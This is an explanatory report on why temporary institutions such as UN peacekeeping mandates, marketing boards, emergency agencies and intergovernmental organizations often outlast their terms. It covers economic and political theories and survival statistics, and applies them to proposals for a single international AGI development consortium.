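# Temporary Monopolies and Emergency Institutions That Outlived Their Purpose

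## What counts as a temporary institution, and why AGI proposals raise the question

A temporary institution is a body, a legal power or an exclusive right whose founders gave it an end date, a renewal date or a finite task. Some close on schedule and others last for generations. In 1978, after Israel invaded southern Lebanon, the UN Security Council sent a peacekeeping force there, the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL). The Council's *Resolution 426 (1978)* set it up "for an initial period of six months". The Council kept renewing the force's mandate (the tasks and powers that founders give a body, often for a fixed term) for 47 years. In August 2025 it voted to renew the mandate "for a final time" and to end operations on 31 December 2026 (*Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate*, 2025). The peacekeepers may still keep some of their duties after that, because France is drafting a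 resolution to extend them, according to *France drafting UN resolution to extend some UNIFIL duties, Lebanese PM says* (Ali, 2026).

Some chartered trading companies, wartime marketing boards, emergency laws and UN agencies were meant to be temporary but outlived their purpose. This history now matters for AI policy because several writers have proposed that governments give one international body the sole right to build the most advanced AI. Anyone weighing such a plan needs to know roughly how often temporary institutions end when their founders intended.

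### Terms, renewals and tasks

Founders can limit an institution to a fixed term, a renewable term, or a finite task with no set end date. These limits differ mainly in what happens if nobody makes a decision.

An institution with a fixed term ends on a set date, under what lawyers call an expiry clause or sunset clause. New START, the 2010 treaty in which the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that could be extended by up to five years. The two governments used the extension, and the treaty has now expired, as Finke (2026) recounts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a survey of how treaties end.

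A renewable term also carries a date, but the founders plan from the start to reconsider the matter. UNIFIL, the UN force in Lebanon, could continue past its first six months only if the Security Council so decided. Other arrangements continue unless someone acts to end them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, had a first term of about 14 years and would have continued after that unless a signatory gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended with its first term, on 31 December 1936.

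The loosest limit on a temporary institution is a finite task with no end date. The institution continues until someone with the authority declares the work complete, and founders seldom write down who that is or what test applies. Finke reviewed the main arms-control and environmental agreements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before the goal is reached.

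That gap has legal consequences for an intergovernmental organization (IGO), an organization that three or more states create by agreement and that has its own secretariat. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty ends either as its own provisions specify or when all the parties consent. If the founding treaty has no provisions on how it ends, one unwilling member can usually keep it formally in force, apart from a few narrow grounds such as a fundamental change of circumstances.

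Founders sometimes set a task rather than a date as the limit because a date may be wrong. Finke rates fixed time limits high on verifiability but low on accuracy, since the danger may pass years before the date or be at its worst when the date arrives. A task-based limit follows the problem, but the parties can argue endlessly over whether they have finished the task. Many founding texts mix the two, which is sensible enough, though it leaves room for dispute over which limit governs.

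### What survives, and in what form

It also matters what outlives its purpose. It may be the organization, with its staff, budget and buildings, or a legal power, such as the power to detain people without trial or to fix prices. It may also be a legal monopoly, which allows one body to do something that the law forbids to everyone else.

An institution's powers and the organization that holds them can end at different times. A marketing board can lose its monopoly over a country's wheat and continue as an ordinary trader. A wartime ministry can close while another department inherits its powers, and an emergency law can remain in force without an organization of its own. Many loose claims about immortal bureaucracies come from not specifying whether the power or the organization survived.

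With that in mind, a temporary institution can meet one of five fates:

- It ends on time, as New START did once its one extension had run out.
- Its founders or their successors abolish it later, after it has overrun.
- They renew it again and again without ever making it permanent. This was UNIFIL's position until 2025.
- It takes on a new purpose when the first one is achieved or obsolete. This is mission redefinition; sociologists speak of goal succession.
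- They drop the limit and make it permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

One institution can pass through several of these in turn, and the boundaries blur when a successor body (a new organization that takes over an old one's functions, staff or powers) replaces it. The same happens when one treaty follows another. New START was the third in a line that began with the START treaty of 1991. The line can be counted as three treaties that ended, or as one arrangement that legally limited American and Russian warheads for some three decades.

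A temporary institution that lasts a long time has not necessarily failed, because the original problem may have lasted just as long. In the same resolution that closed down the UN's interim force in Lebanon, the Security Council found that the situation there still threatened international peace. Naharnet's *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan* (2026) reports that Israeli troops occupy large parts of the south after another war this year, and that the Lebanese government wants the force to stay. Israel considers the mission a failure and points to the military build-up of Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group, while the peacekeepers credit the mission with helping to preserve 17 years of calm. The mission's 48-year length does not settle that disagreement.

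Deciding whether an institution has outlived its purpose requires asking both whether the problem still exists and whether the institution is still a reasonable way to deal with it. An institution that continues after the problem has gone has clearly outlived its purpose. Cases are harder to judge when the institution is also the main source of information about whether the problem persists, since its staff have a stake in the answer.

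### The proposal for an AGI consortium

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, but writers and companies differ on what qualifies. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, requires a system to do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that the company's newly released Astra model could already qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the law gave one body the sole right to build AGI, people who defined it this differently would disagree about who was breaking the law.

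Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would avoid the difficulty by regulating computing power instead. They propose a treaty organization that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. They argue that inspecting finished systems is inadequate because a model can gain dangerous abilities during training. They conclude that supervision has to begin earlier, and that this requires one tightly controlled facility and a ban on advanced development everywhere else.

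Under the ban, each member state would outlaw any training run (the computation that produces a model) above a set size and require cloud-computing companies to refuse such jobs. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips, and would withhold these chips and the machines that make them from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Computing power is a practical thing to limit because it is physical and easy to detect. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing, so they propose lowering the threshold over time. The exclusive right would then cover smaller and smaller projects without anyone voting to expand it.

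Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models about as capable as the best then available (GPT-4, in 2023), rework them until they were provably safe, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The site would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would face prison for breaking their secrecy agreements, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar work after they left. The paper accepts that this much centralization could slow safety research, and allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead of a single site.

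Member countries would share the benefits, starting with scientific results, in medicine for example, which cost almost nothing to pass on. Later, if general-purpose systems proved controllable, the members would divide the economic gains equitably. The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud. The paper leaves to others the politics of getting states to agree, and it sets no end date for the consortium.

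Whether the consortium counts as a temporary institution therefore depends on how one reads the proposal. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month that recommends the same body, proposes letting innovation proceed once world leaders and AI experts have judged it safe and beneficial. That looks like a finite task with no end date. The design also includes all three things that can outlast a purpose: an organization, an exclusive right, and a set of powers over chips and cloud companies. The member states would hold the powers rather than the consortium, so the ban would remain in force if the facility closed. The facility would also remain, with its staff and models, if the ban were lifted.

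Some plans for slowing AI down don't involve a monopoly. For example, an essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends a verified slowdown between the United States and China in which several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, slowly and in the open. Governments would still have to decide when to relax the limits, but no developer would hold an exclusive right that it might want to keep.

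### Why both sides ask how it would end

Critics worry about concentrated power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concerns a merger of Western efforts, not a world body, but its central argument applies to both. When several developers compete, each has to sell its best systems and has the expertise to expose the others' misconduct. A single project can have rules to the same effect, such as limits on its authority or a duty to license its models, but these are easier to abandon because the project's survival does not depend on keeping them. The note tentatively opposes centralization and stresses how uncertain that judgement is. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which describes itself as one-sided, accepts that an international coalition would be better than a company or a single country. It still doubts that such a coalition would be legitimate without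 real support from citizens, which would be hard to obtain if AI were advancing fast.

In October 2025, a proposed ban on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly everything) led to a dispute over the condition for ending it. Thousands of people signed a statement calling for the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that enforcing this would take a global organization with "essentially unchecked power", as Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball added that he would have kept quiet about a ban with no end. He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he could not see how research would proceed under it. Others replied that states ban unsafe technologies all the time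 without creating an all-powerful body, and Mowshowitz, who signed, thinks Ball left out the options in between. That reply is fair for a plain prohibition, but it helps the consortium less, since one body would be developing the technology that everyone else was barred from developing.

Supporters raise the same question for a different reason. Forethought's proposal for an international project calls for "at least a short-term monopoly", because a developer without rivals could pause for months at a dangerous moment. Its companion note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), argues that the monopoly should be temporary because, if AI progress became very fast, the first project to reach AGI might gain such an advantage that it became a world government in practice, whatever its charter said. Nobody can design a good world government in advance, so the note recommends a time-limited arrangement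 that the members must renegotiate. Finke observes that the question of how limits on AI would end has received little attention so far, and that some people see the lack of agreement on it as an obstacle to signing anything.

### Evidence, and the trouble with famous survivors

Nobody has run an AGI consortium, so the evidence must come from older institutions. Theories from economics, political science and sociology suggest why a body might become hard to close. Statistical studies count how many organizations die and at what age. Case histories, from the East India Company to the monopolies that states created for atomic energy and satellites, show in detail how this happened. Other cases show what was different when founders did manage to close an institution.

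Case histories cannot show how often temporary bodies outlive their term, and the best-known ones are a biased sample because historians rarely write about bodies that closed on schedule. Suppose that founders create 100 temporary bodies and 90 close on schedule. If historians write about all 10 survivors and only one of the other 90, then 10 of the 11 bodies in the literature, about 91 per cent, will have outlived their term, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

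Looking only at institutions that exist today produces a similar error, even if nobody is picking out the interesting ones. If governments created ten bodies every year that lasted one year each, and one that lasted fifty, then after half a century 60 bodies would exist, 50 of them long-lived. Someone who surveyed them would conclude that five in six bodies are long-lived, although ten of every eleven created lasted only a year.

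Although the numbers are invented, the distortion is real, and it always makes temporary institutions look more durable than they are. A study can avoid it by starting from a complete list of the bodies founded in some period, following every one, and deciding beforehand whether a merger or name change counts as an end.

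## Theories of why temporary institutions persist

Most explanations of why temporary institutions persist date from the 1960s to the 1980s, when economists and political scientists asked why people keep institutions that no longer do their original job. Several of these explanations can apply to the same institution. They all compete with a simpler one, that people still need the institution.

### Concentrated gains and spread-out losses

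Suppose a wartime government gives 4,000 growers the exclusive right to sell a crop, which raises its price. When the war ends, the right is worth $25,000 a year to each grower and costs each of 25 million consumers $5 a year. (These figures are made up.) The growers gain $100 million a year and the consumers lose $125 million, so abolishing the right would leave the country $25 million a year better off. But each grower has good reason to hire a lawyer, visit the capital and vote on this issue alone, while an hour spent writing to a legislator is probably worth more to a consumer than the $5 at stake.

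In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups can organize while very large ones usually cannot. His encyclopedia entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) sets out the reasoning. If a group wins a tariff or a higher price, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation grows with the size of the group, because one of ten identical members collects a tenth of whatever that member's own effort wins for the group, while one of a million collects a millionth. Olson pointed out that no major country has an organization that most of its consumers belong to and that works mainly for them, and that the same is true of taxpayers and the unemployed.

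By this reasoning, 4,000 growers are also a large group. A grower who gives $1,000 to a lobby gets back one four-thousandth of what the money wins, so the gift pays only if it wins the growers $4 million. Olson argued that large groups organize when they have "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. American farm organizations, for example, got most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives paid. A marketing board, the body that runs a legal crop monopoly, makes organizing even easier because it already has a list of the growers and handles their money. A temporary institution can thus help create its own constituency, the people who gain from it and later keep it going by defending it.

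Olson thought that groups need a long time to organize, and that war, revolution or repression can destroy their organizations. If so, a privilege should be easiest to remove when it is new or after an upheaval. Repeals that come late, in quiet times and against a well-organized constituency count against the theory, at least in its simple form. Some are fairly easy to explain, because the losses from the privilege were less spread out than they looked. If ten food companies buy most of a protected crop, each loses millions a year and has as much reason to hire lawyers as any grower.

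### When the gain is already in the price

Olson's growers are defending a profit, but Gordon Tullock, a founder of public choice (the economic study of politics), noticed that people defending a privilege often make no special profit from it. *The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock 1975) explains why. If the growers can sell their rights, buyers will compare the income with what the same money would earn elsewhere. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a right to $25,000 a year forever is worth $25,000 ÷ 0.05, or $500,000. Economists call this capitalization. The first holder can sell for that sum and retire. The second holder pays $500,000 to receive $25,000 a year, the same as a 5 per cent bond would pay, and so earns only a normal return. Consumers still pay the extra $5 a year, but the current growers make no unusual profit from it. If the government abolishes the right, the second holder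 loses $500,000, and one who borrowed the money is ruined.

In the Independent Institute's *Gordon Tullock and the Transitional Gains Trap*, the economic historian Robert Higgs uses American lemon growers as an example of the trap. In the 1930s the federal government let lemon growers run a cartel that restricted supply. Land that carried the right to grow lemons became more expensive, and the people who owned it at the time took the whole gain. Later buyers paid for the cartel's profits in the price of the land. After the Depression ended, ending the cartel would have cost these buyers heavily, so they had a strong reason to lobby against it.

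In principle the government could buy the growers out. Paying all 4,000 of them $500,000 would cost $2 billion. Borrowing that at 5 per cent would cost $100 million a year in interest, or $4 per consumer, less than the $5 each would save. But someone would have to organize the consumers, which is the problem Olson identified, and voters may not want to pay to remove a privilege they have been paying for all along. Governments sometimes compensate in kind instead. According to *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (2004), Dublin gave new taxi licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers.

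That article concluded that the harm from restrictive licensing was irreversible, and that New York could not free its taxi trade without wiping out the savings of owner-drivers. Within about a decade, regulators in several American cities and states had let drivers for companies such as Uber compete with licensed taxis. The value of taxi medallions, the tradable permits, dropped sharply, and *Regulatory Takings and Ridesharing* (Suska 2016) described an unresolved dispute in the federal courts over whether governments owed the owners compensation. The trap can therefore break, and in this case the owners faced an opponent as concentrated as they were, a company with much to gain from opening the market.

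A reader's comment on Econlib (2018) raises a good objection to Tullock. Repeal would cost the first owner and a later owner the same $25,000 a year, and the price the later owner paid is gone either way, so the later owner has no greater financial reason to fight repeal. I think the two cases do look different to a legislator, because repeal takes a windfall from the first owner but ruins the later one, who never had a windfall. Tullock himself stressed the injury rather than the incentive, writing that later holders are usually "injured by cancellation of the original gift" (quoted in Moorhouse, *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?*, 1984).

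The transitional gains trap can arise even without a right that people can sell. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, applied it to the state university in South Carolina. Its first students gained a good deal because few people had degrees. As more enrolled, the advantage shrank until the marginal student was no better off than if they had gone straight to work. Yet closing the university would still have hurt whoever was enrolled at the time.

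An expiry clause should weaken the trap if buyers believe it. If everyone expects the growers' right to end in ten years, it is worth only about $193,000, and with two years left about $46,500. Holders who bought at those prices lose nothing they paid for when the right ends on time. If the right still trades near $500,000 two years before its end date, buyers expect a renewal, and they will demand one because they would otherwise lose most of what they paid. Market prices for rights that are about to expire would therefore be a fairly direct test of whether a time limit is credible.

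### Staff and suppliers

Even temporary institutions that hand out no valuable rights employ people. Anthony Downs, an American economist, sorted officials by motive in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Some are "climbers" who want promotion, some are "conservers" who want to keep what they have, and others care mainly about a policy, an agency or the public good. Downs thought a government bureau is most likely to close when it is new. Once established, it has clients who press for its services and officials who would rather change its functions than see it close.

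William Niskanen, a former US defence department analyst, built a mathematical model of bureaucracy in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). He assumed that officials maximize their bureau's total budget, because salary, power, reputation and most other things they might want rise with it. He also assumed that a bureau offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a whole programme for a lump sum, which the sponsor can only accept or reject. The bureau can then expand until its budget equals the programme's total value to the public.

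In his worked example, the public values the first unit of the service at 200, and each further unit at 1 less than the one before. The supply price starts at 75 and rises by 0.25 a unit. Competing firms would produce 100 units, which the public would value at 15,000 and buy for 10,000, a gain of 5,000. A bureau would produce about 167 units at a cost of 19,444, which equals their value to the public, so the public gains nothing. The suppliers (including staff whose skills are hard to use elsewhere) earn a surplus of 3,472 under the bureau, against 1,250 under competition.

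Who gains from a bureau matters more to its persistence than how much extra output it produces. Niskanen accepted that public demand may explain why a government founds a bureau. But once the public gains nothing on balance, it has little reason to defend the bureau, and the bureau and its suppliers have the main interest in keeping it going.

Critics attacked nearly every part of the model. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, pointed out that the result holds only if the bureau can extract the full value of every unit from its sponsor, like a seller who charges a different price for each one. A legislature that knows the costs, or can buy the service elsewhere, has no reason to pay so much. Other critics doubted the motive, because officials may prefer slack, meaning spare staff and an easier life, to a large budget, an objection that Miller and Moe recorded in 1983.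 Officials may also prefer a small office close to ministers to a large one that delivers services.

*The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer 2013), an obituary by a former student, recounts how Niskanen revised his model. In 1975 he proposed that bureaucrats maximize their "discretionary budget" instead of their total budget. The discretionary budget is the part left after covering the minimum cost of the work. Civil servants cannot pocket this money as a private manager might, so they spend it on comfort and slack. By 1991 Niskanen accepted that some officials are zealots for their bureau's output. Weimer considers the evidence for the model mixed. In one survey, reported in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), senior US federal executives wanted less public spending than the general public did, even in the areas their own departments handled.

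These criticisms are more damaging to Niskanen's account of why bureaus grow than to the idea that staff help bureaus survive. The survival argument requires only that employees want to keep their jobs and know more about the work than the people who decide its future. An official who never asks for a larger budget may still write the report that recommends keeping the body for another three years. The survival argument would be weaker if bodies whose staff had guaranteed jobs elsewhere lasted as long as other bodies, or if officials often proposed closing their own.

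### Crises that leave something behind

Higgs's own theory, set out in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), is that government growth in emergencies works like a "ratchet", a device that turns one way and resists turning back. Government grows at its ordinary pace, expands abruptly in a war or depression, stays large until the crisis ends, shrinks, and then resumes its ordinary growth from a higher level than before. In a 2011 interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), Higgs specified that government shrinks after a crisis, but not to the level it would have reached without the crisis.

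How much the government would have spent without a crisis is a matter of guesswork. US federal spending rose from 10 per cent of national output in 1939 to 15 per cent in 1949, according to FEE's *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (1999), also by Higgs. Some of that rise might have happened without the war, and only the rest is due to the ratchet effect. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a critique quoted by Econlib (2014), thought most of the growth would have happened anyway. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet its government is one of the largest in the developed world relative to its economy.

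Higgs's ratchet describes government as a whole, and it can operate even if nearly every emergency agency closes. The United States set up more than 5,000 mobilization agencies, boards and committees during the First World War and had scrapped most of its economic controls by the end of 1920. What remained was often an idea, or a power that had moved into an ordinary department. In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), Higgs complained that economists tested his theory on spending alone, when the lasting effects were also institutional and ideological. One example was the generation of lawyers and academics who served in Washington during the Second World War and went home with contacts and a taste for power, which shaped foreign policy for decades.

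In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule found that defenders of the ratchet theory had no mechanism that lets constitutional powers grow in an emergency but stops them from shrinking afterwards. They thought long-term changes in technology and population were a more plausible cause of the growth of executive power. Other theories can partly fill this gap. An emergency agency creates people who gain from it, and they can organize, buy in and lobby like any other constituency.

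Statistical tests have not settled the matter:

- Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, followed 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and found mostly insignificant effects of crises on the size and scope of government. Inflation and currency crises actually led to less regulation over the following ten years.
- Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, used 69 countries and found some evidence that certain crisis policies become permanent, whatever the ideology of later governments.
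- *Cyclical ratcheting in government spending* reports that in the rich countries of the OECD, between 1975 and 1998, spending rose as a share of output in recessions and fell only part of the way back in expansions.

None of these studies covers a world war, where Higgs's case is strongest. But Young and Bologna measured scope as well as spending, so Higgs's complaint about economists is not enough to dismiss their result.

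A later extension of the ratchet effect deals with crises that never quite end. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, describe work on relations between the United States and China since the 1970s in which each government treats the other's expansion as an emergency, so neither gets a calm period in which it might cut back.

### The cost of a replacement

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that states keep international institutions because maintaining them is easier than building new ones. Founding one takes years of negotiation. Once it exists, officials learn how to use it, governments adjust their own rules to fit it, and giving it an extra problem takes less effort than founding another body. States may therefore sensibly keep a mediocre institution even after the conditions that produced it have gone. Unlike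 the earlier explanations, this one does not depend on anyone gaining at the public's expense.

An institution can persist without capture or deception if replacing it would cost more than the improvement is worth. Suppose an existing body is worth $60 million a year to its members after running costs, and a better-designed one would be worth $70 million. At a 5 per cent discount rate, the extra $10 million a year is worth $200 million today. If negotiating a new treaty and going without either body during the transition would cost $300 million, the members should keep the old body, even if they are dissatisfied with it.

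Keohane's argument that institutions are hard to replace explains why members put up with a poor one that still does something for them, but not why they keep paying for one that does nothing, unless they expect to need it again. The argument would be weaker if members often replaced working institutions with little difficulty, or if institutions survived long after their members stopped using them. The second pattern would suggest that staff and suppliers keep institutions going.

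### A new mission

An institution whose task is finished still has trained staff, a reputation, and perhaps a list of donors. Its leaders look for another task that suits these resources, and its funders may agree because adapting an existing body is cheaper than creating a new one. The usual example of this mission redefinition is the March of Dimes, an American charity that turned from polio to birth defects.

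The explanation combines a motive from Downs with a saving from Keohane, and the two have different implications. If the staff sought the task to keep their jobs, the institution has become entrenched, meaning its creators now find it hard to end. If the founders or funders already had the task in mind and gave it to the nearest competent body, they have made good use of an existing institution. Minutes and correspondence can often show who proposed the change and whether they did so before or after the first mission ended. Bodies that disband with an obvious next task within reach are hard to explain if staff seek new tasks to keep their jobs.

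### Defaults and vetoes

The rules for making a decision can matter as much as the interests behind it. One example is a council of fifteen states in which any one of five permanent members can veto a decision.

- The body continues until the council votes to close it: one permanent member that wants to keep it can defeat the other fourteen.
- The body lapses unless the council votes to renew it: one permanent member that wants to close it can defeat the other fourteen.

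In both cases, the veto protects the default outcome, which is whatever happens if the council decides nothing. If each of the five permanent members were equally likely to want the body kept or closed, and they decided independently, the default would have a large effect. A body that continues by default closes only if all five want it closed, which has a probability of one in 2⁵, so it would survive about 97 per cent of the time. A body that lapses by default survives only if all five want it kept, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time, even with the same members holding the same opinions. Real governments talk to each other and trade favours, so the real gap is smaller, but it should run in the same direction.

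A change in the rules can also unintentionally make an emergency harder to end. The US National Emergencies Act once let the two houses of Congress end a presidential emergency by majority vote, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled out such votes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and Congress amended the Act. Ending an emergency over the president's objection now takes two-thirds of each house, a change Weitzman (2021) criticizes in *Back to Good*.

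A renewal date gives opponents an opening, but they may not use it. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed each renewal of UNIFIL, the UN force in Lebanon, but for decades none did. Israel's parliament renews the state of emergency every year, and *Permanent Emergency* describes how the vote has become routine and predictable. Those who block a renewal are blamed for what happens next, but voting for another year seldom brings blame. A member that dislikes the body may also get more by threatening a veto than by casting one, for instance a smaller budget or a narrower mandate. Legislators may even like short terms, because the people who profit from a privilege must seek their support each time it expires.

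If bodies with expiry clauses lasted as long as similar bodies without them, it would not matter much whether a body expires or continues by default. The comparison is difficult because founders probably attach expiry clauses to bodies they already doubt, which would tend to close early anyway.

### The need may simply have lasted

All of these explanations assume that the institution has outlived its use, but often nobody has established this. Governments tend to choose a short first term to reassure opponents or get a quick agreement, rather than because anyone has estimated how long the problem will last. When an institution outlasts its first term, that may therefore show only that the term was too short.

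The continuing-need explanation also accounts for some facts that are hard to explain with the other theories. Government has grown in countries with very different histories of war and crisis, which suggests that citizens everywhere wanted more of what it provides as they grew richer and lived longer. Hall and Yonk favour Higgs's theory, but they list citizen demand and technological change among its rivals and accept that Higgs's ratchet can operate alongside them. The continuing-need explanation also has the advantage of not requiring anyone to be foolish or corrupt. Legislators who renew a body twenty times have considered it each time, even if only briefly.

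The view that institutions persist because they meet a need also has a weakness, since almost any surviving institution can be said to meet one. Growers who borrowed to expand because the government guaranteed their price do need the guarantee now, but the guarantee created that need, and the original reason for it may have vanished long ago. *Policy Persistence and Rent Extraction (2013)* presents a model in which both explanations are true in turn. Politicians first support a lobby's project because it brings clear economic benefits, then keep supporting it after the benefits have run out, at a cost to everyone else.

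Telling the two explanations apart requires a measure of the problem that does not come from the institution itself. For a crop monopoly, this might be how far prices swing in neighbouring countries that have no monopoly. A researcher could then take a group of bodies whose problem ended at about the same time, such as at the end of a war, and see which of them closed. If institutions persist because they are needed, most should close within a few years, regardless of their political support. If they persist because they are entrenched, the survivors should be the ones with tradable rights, large staffs or legal rules that keep them open unless someone acts to close them.

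Who argues for renewal is also evidence of why an institution persists. If the institution is still needed, its intended beneficiaries should argue for it, such as consumers who want steady supplies or villagers who want peacekeepers. Niskanen's model predicts that its staff and suppliers will do so. This evidence is imperfect because a well-run lobby will also recruit some of the beneficiaries.

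Abolishing an institution gives the most direct evidence of whether it is still needed. If governments soon rebuild it, they probably needed it, although a determined constituency can also win back a privilege. If the problem does not return, the institution had probably outlived its use. It is harder to judge an institution that suppresses the problem that justifies it. A border may be quiet because of the peacekeepers or because the dispute is over, and nobody can be sure which until the peacekeepers leave.

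## Statistical studies of how long institutions last

Several researchers have counted how many public bodies end and at what age, mainly US federal agencies and intergovernmental organizations. No published study appears to sample only institutions founded as temporary. The existing counts mostly cover bodies founded without an end date, so they provide only a baseline for judging temporary ones. If ordinary agencies and treaty organizations often end within a few decades, a temporary one that lasts seventy years has lasted longer than many bodies that were meant to be permanent.

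### US federal agencies

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923, 27 had disappeared by 1973, which is about 15 per cent, or about 0.3 per cent a year. Kaufman concluded that agencies do die, but seldom.

Kaufman's method could not detect an agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, because it would be on neither of his lists. Washington set up many emergency bodies in that period, during the Depression and the Second World War. The Works Progress Administration, for example, gave jobs to millions of unemployed people from 1935 to 1943 and then closed. The method therefore left out the agencies needed to test whether temporary bodies end. The 1923 list also consisted of survivors, since it omitted any agency that had already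 failed. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased.

David Lewis, another political scientist, avoided both problems in 2002 by following agencies from their founding. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* summarizes his results. Of the 426 agencies established since 1946, 251 (59 per cent) no longer existed by 1997. The eventual share would be higher, because the newer agencies had been followed for only a few years, seven in the case of one founded in 1990. If the government founded agencies at an even pace and each faced the same risk every year, the figures imply a risk of about 4 per cent a year, more than ten times Kaufman's.

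Part of that gap arises because Lewis counted an agency as dead even if another organization took over its work. He counted the Council on Economic Policy, which opened in 1973, as dead because another White House body, the Economic Policy Board, absorbed it a year later and continued its work under the new name. Many of the other 250 dead agencies also passed their functions to another organization, so fewer than 59 per cent of the agencies had stopped work altogether. Others ended outright, such as the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995.

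Lewis found that agencies were more likely to be terminated if they were small, if they had been created by a president's executive order rather than an act of Congress, or if their opponents had gained power. The termination rate more than doubled in wartime, which suggests that war makes it easier to close agencies as well as to create them.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested Anthony Downs's claim that a bureau becomes safer as it ages. Using data on federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, they found that the risk of closure does not simply decline with age. They reasoned that politicians close an agency only after learning how well it works, so the risk should start low, rise as evidence accumulates, and fall again for agencies judged to work well. Their model also implies that governments short of money should close fewer agencies, because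 closing one has an upfront cost.

Federal agencies may be less durable than businesses. Glor (2013) collected 33 studies of death rates among organizations of all kinds and kept the 21 populations that met two quality tests. The US federal government had the highest average death rate, although she had expected private firms to die fastest. Reorganization may explain part of the difference, since a president can end an agency on paper by moving its staff to another department.

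### Intergovernmental organizations

Many intergovernmental organizations (IGOs) have ceased to exist, though scholars of international relations long assumed that they almost never do. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni tested that assumption by tracing every IGO she could find since 1815. Her first results, published online in 2018, covered 561 organizations founded up to 2005, of which 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. A later version, *What kills international organisations?* (2020), reports 216 deaths among the 561.

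The organizations that had died lasted 23 years on average, with 22 per cent dying within a decade of founding and 51 per cent within two decades. This average leaves out the 343 organizations that were still alive, so it is not the life expectancy of an IGO. Of the 24 organizations founded before 1900, 11 still operated in 2015.

A better estimate also includes organizations that still exist, counting the years each has survived so far. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, used this method on a sample of 150 IGOs between 1815 and 2014 and estimated a median survival time of about 65 years. IGOs that fail usually do so long before that age.

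Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also recorded how the organizations ended:

| How the organization ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor body replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It fell into disuse | 48 |
| It merged with another body | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

These figures add up to 211 of the 218. Nearly half of the deaths were replacements or mergers, in which some of the work usually continued. Only 110 organizations, a fifth of all those ever founded, ended through dissolution, disuse or expiry. Debre and Dijkstra used similar categories and got a similar result. Of their 150 organizations, 36 had died, 9 had been absorbed by another organization, and 16 had been replaced by a new one.

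Four organizations in two centuries ended because their treaties expired. One was the European Coal and Steel Community, which ended in 2002. This is weak evidence about whether end dates work, because most founders set none and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni did not count how many treaties had one. Four expiries would be an excellent record if five treaties had end dates, but a poor one if fifty did.

Disuse is harder to date than formal dissolution. In 1936 Germany withdrew from the commissions that managed shipping on several European rivers. The Elbe and Oder commissions never met again, although nobody formally dissolved them, while the Rhine commission still operates. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organization as dead after ten years without visible activity. In a 2018 study of international economic organizations, Julia Gray added a third category, "zombies", which still exist in name but do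 very little, because she considered a choice between alive and dead too crude. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and started again in 2012. Gray found that organizations with good staff, and secretariats free to make policy, were more likely to stay active.

Zombie organizations, which still exist but are idle, make it harder to estimate how many institutions outlive their purpose. A study that counts only closures treats a zombie with a letterhead and two employees as a survivor, the same as the International Monetary Fund. Idle organizations also cost little to keep, so their members may never bother to close them.

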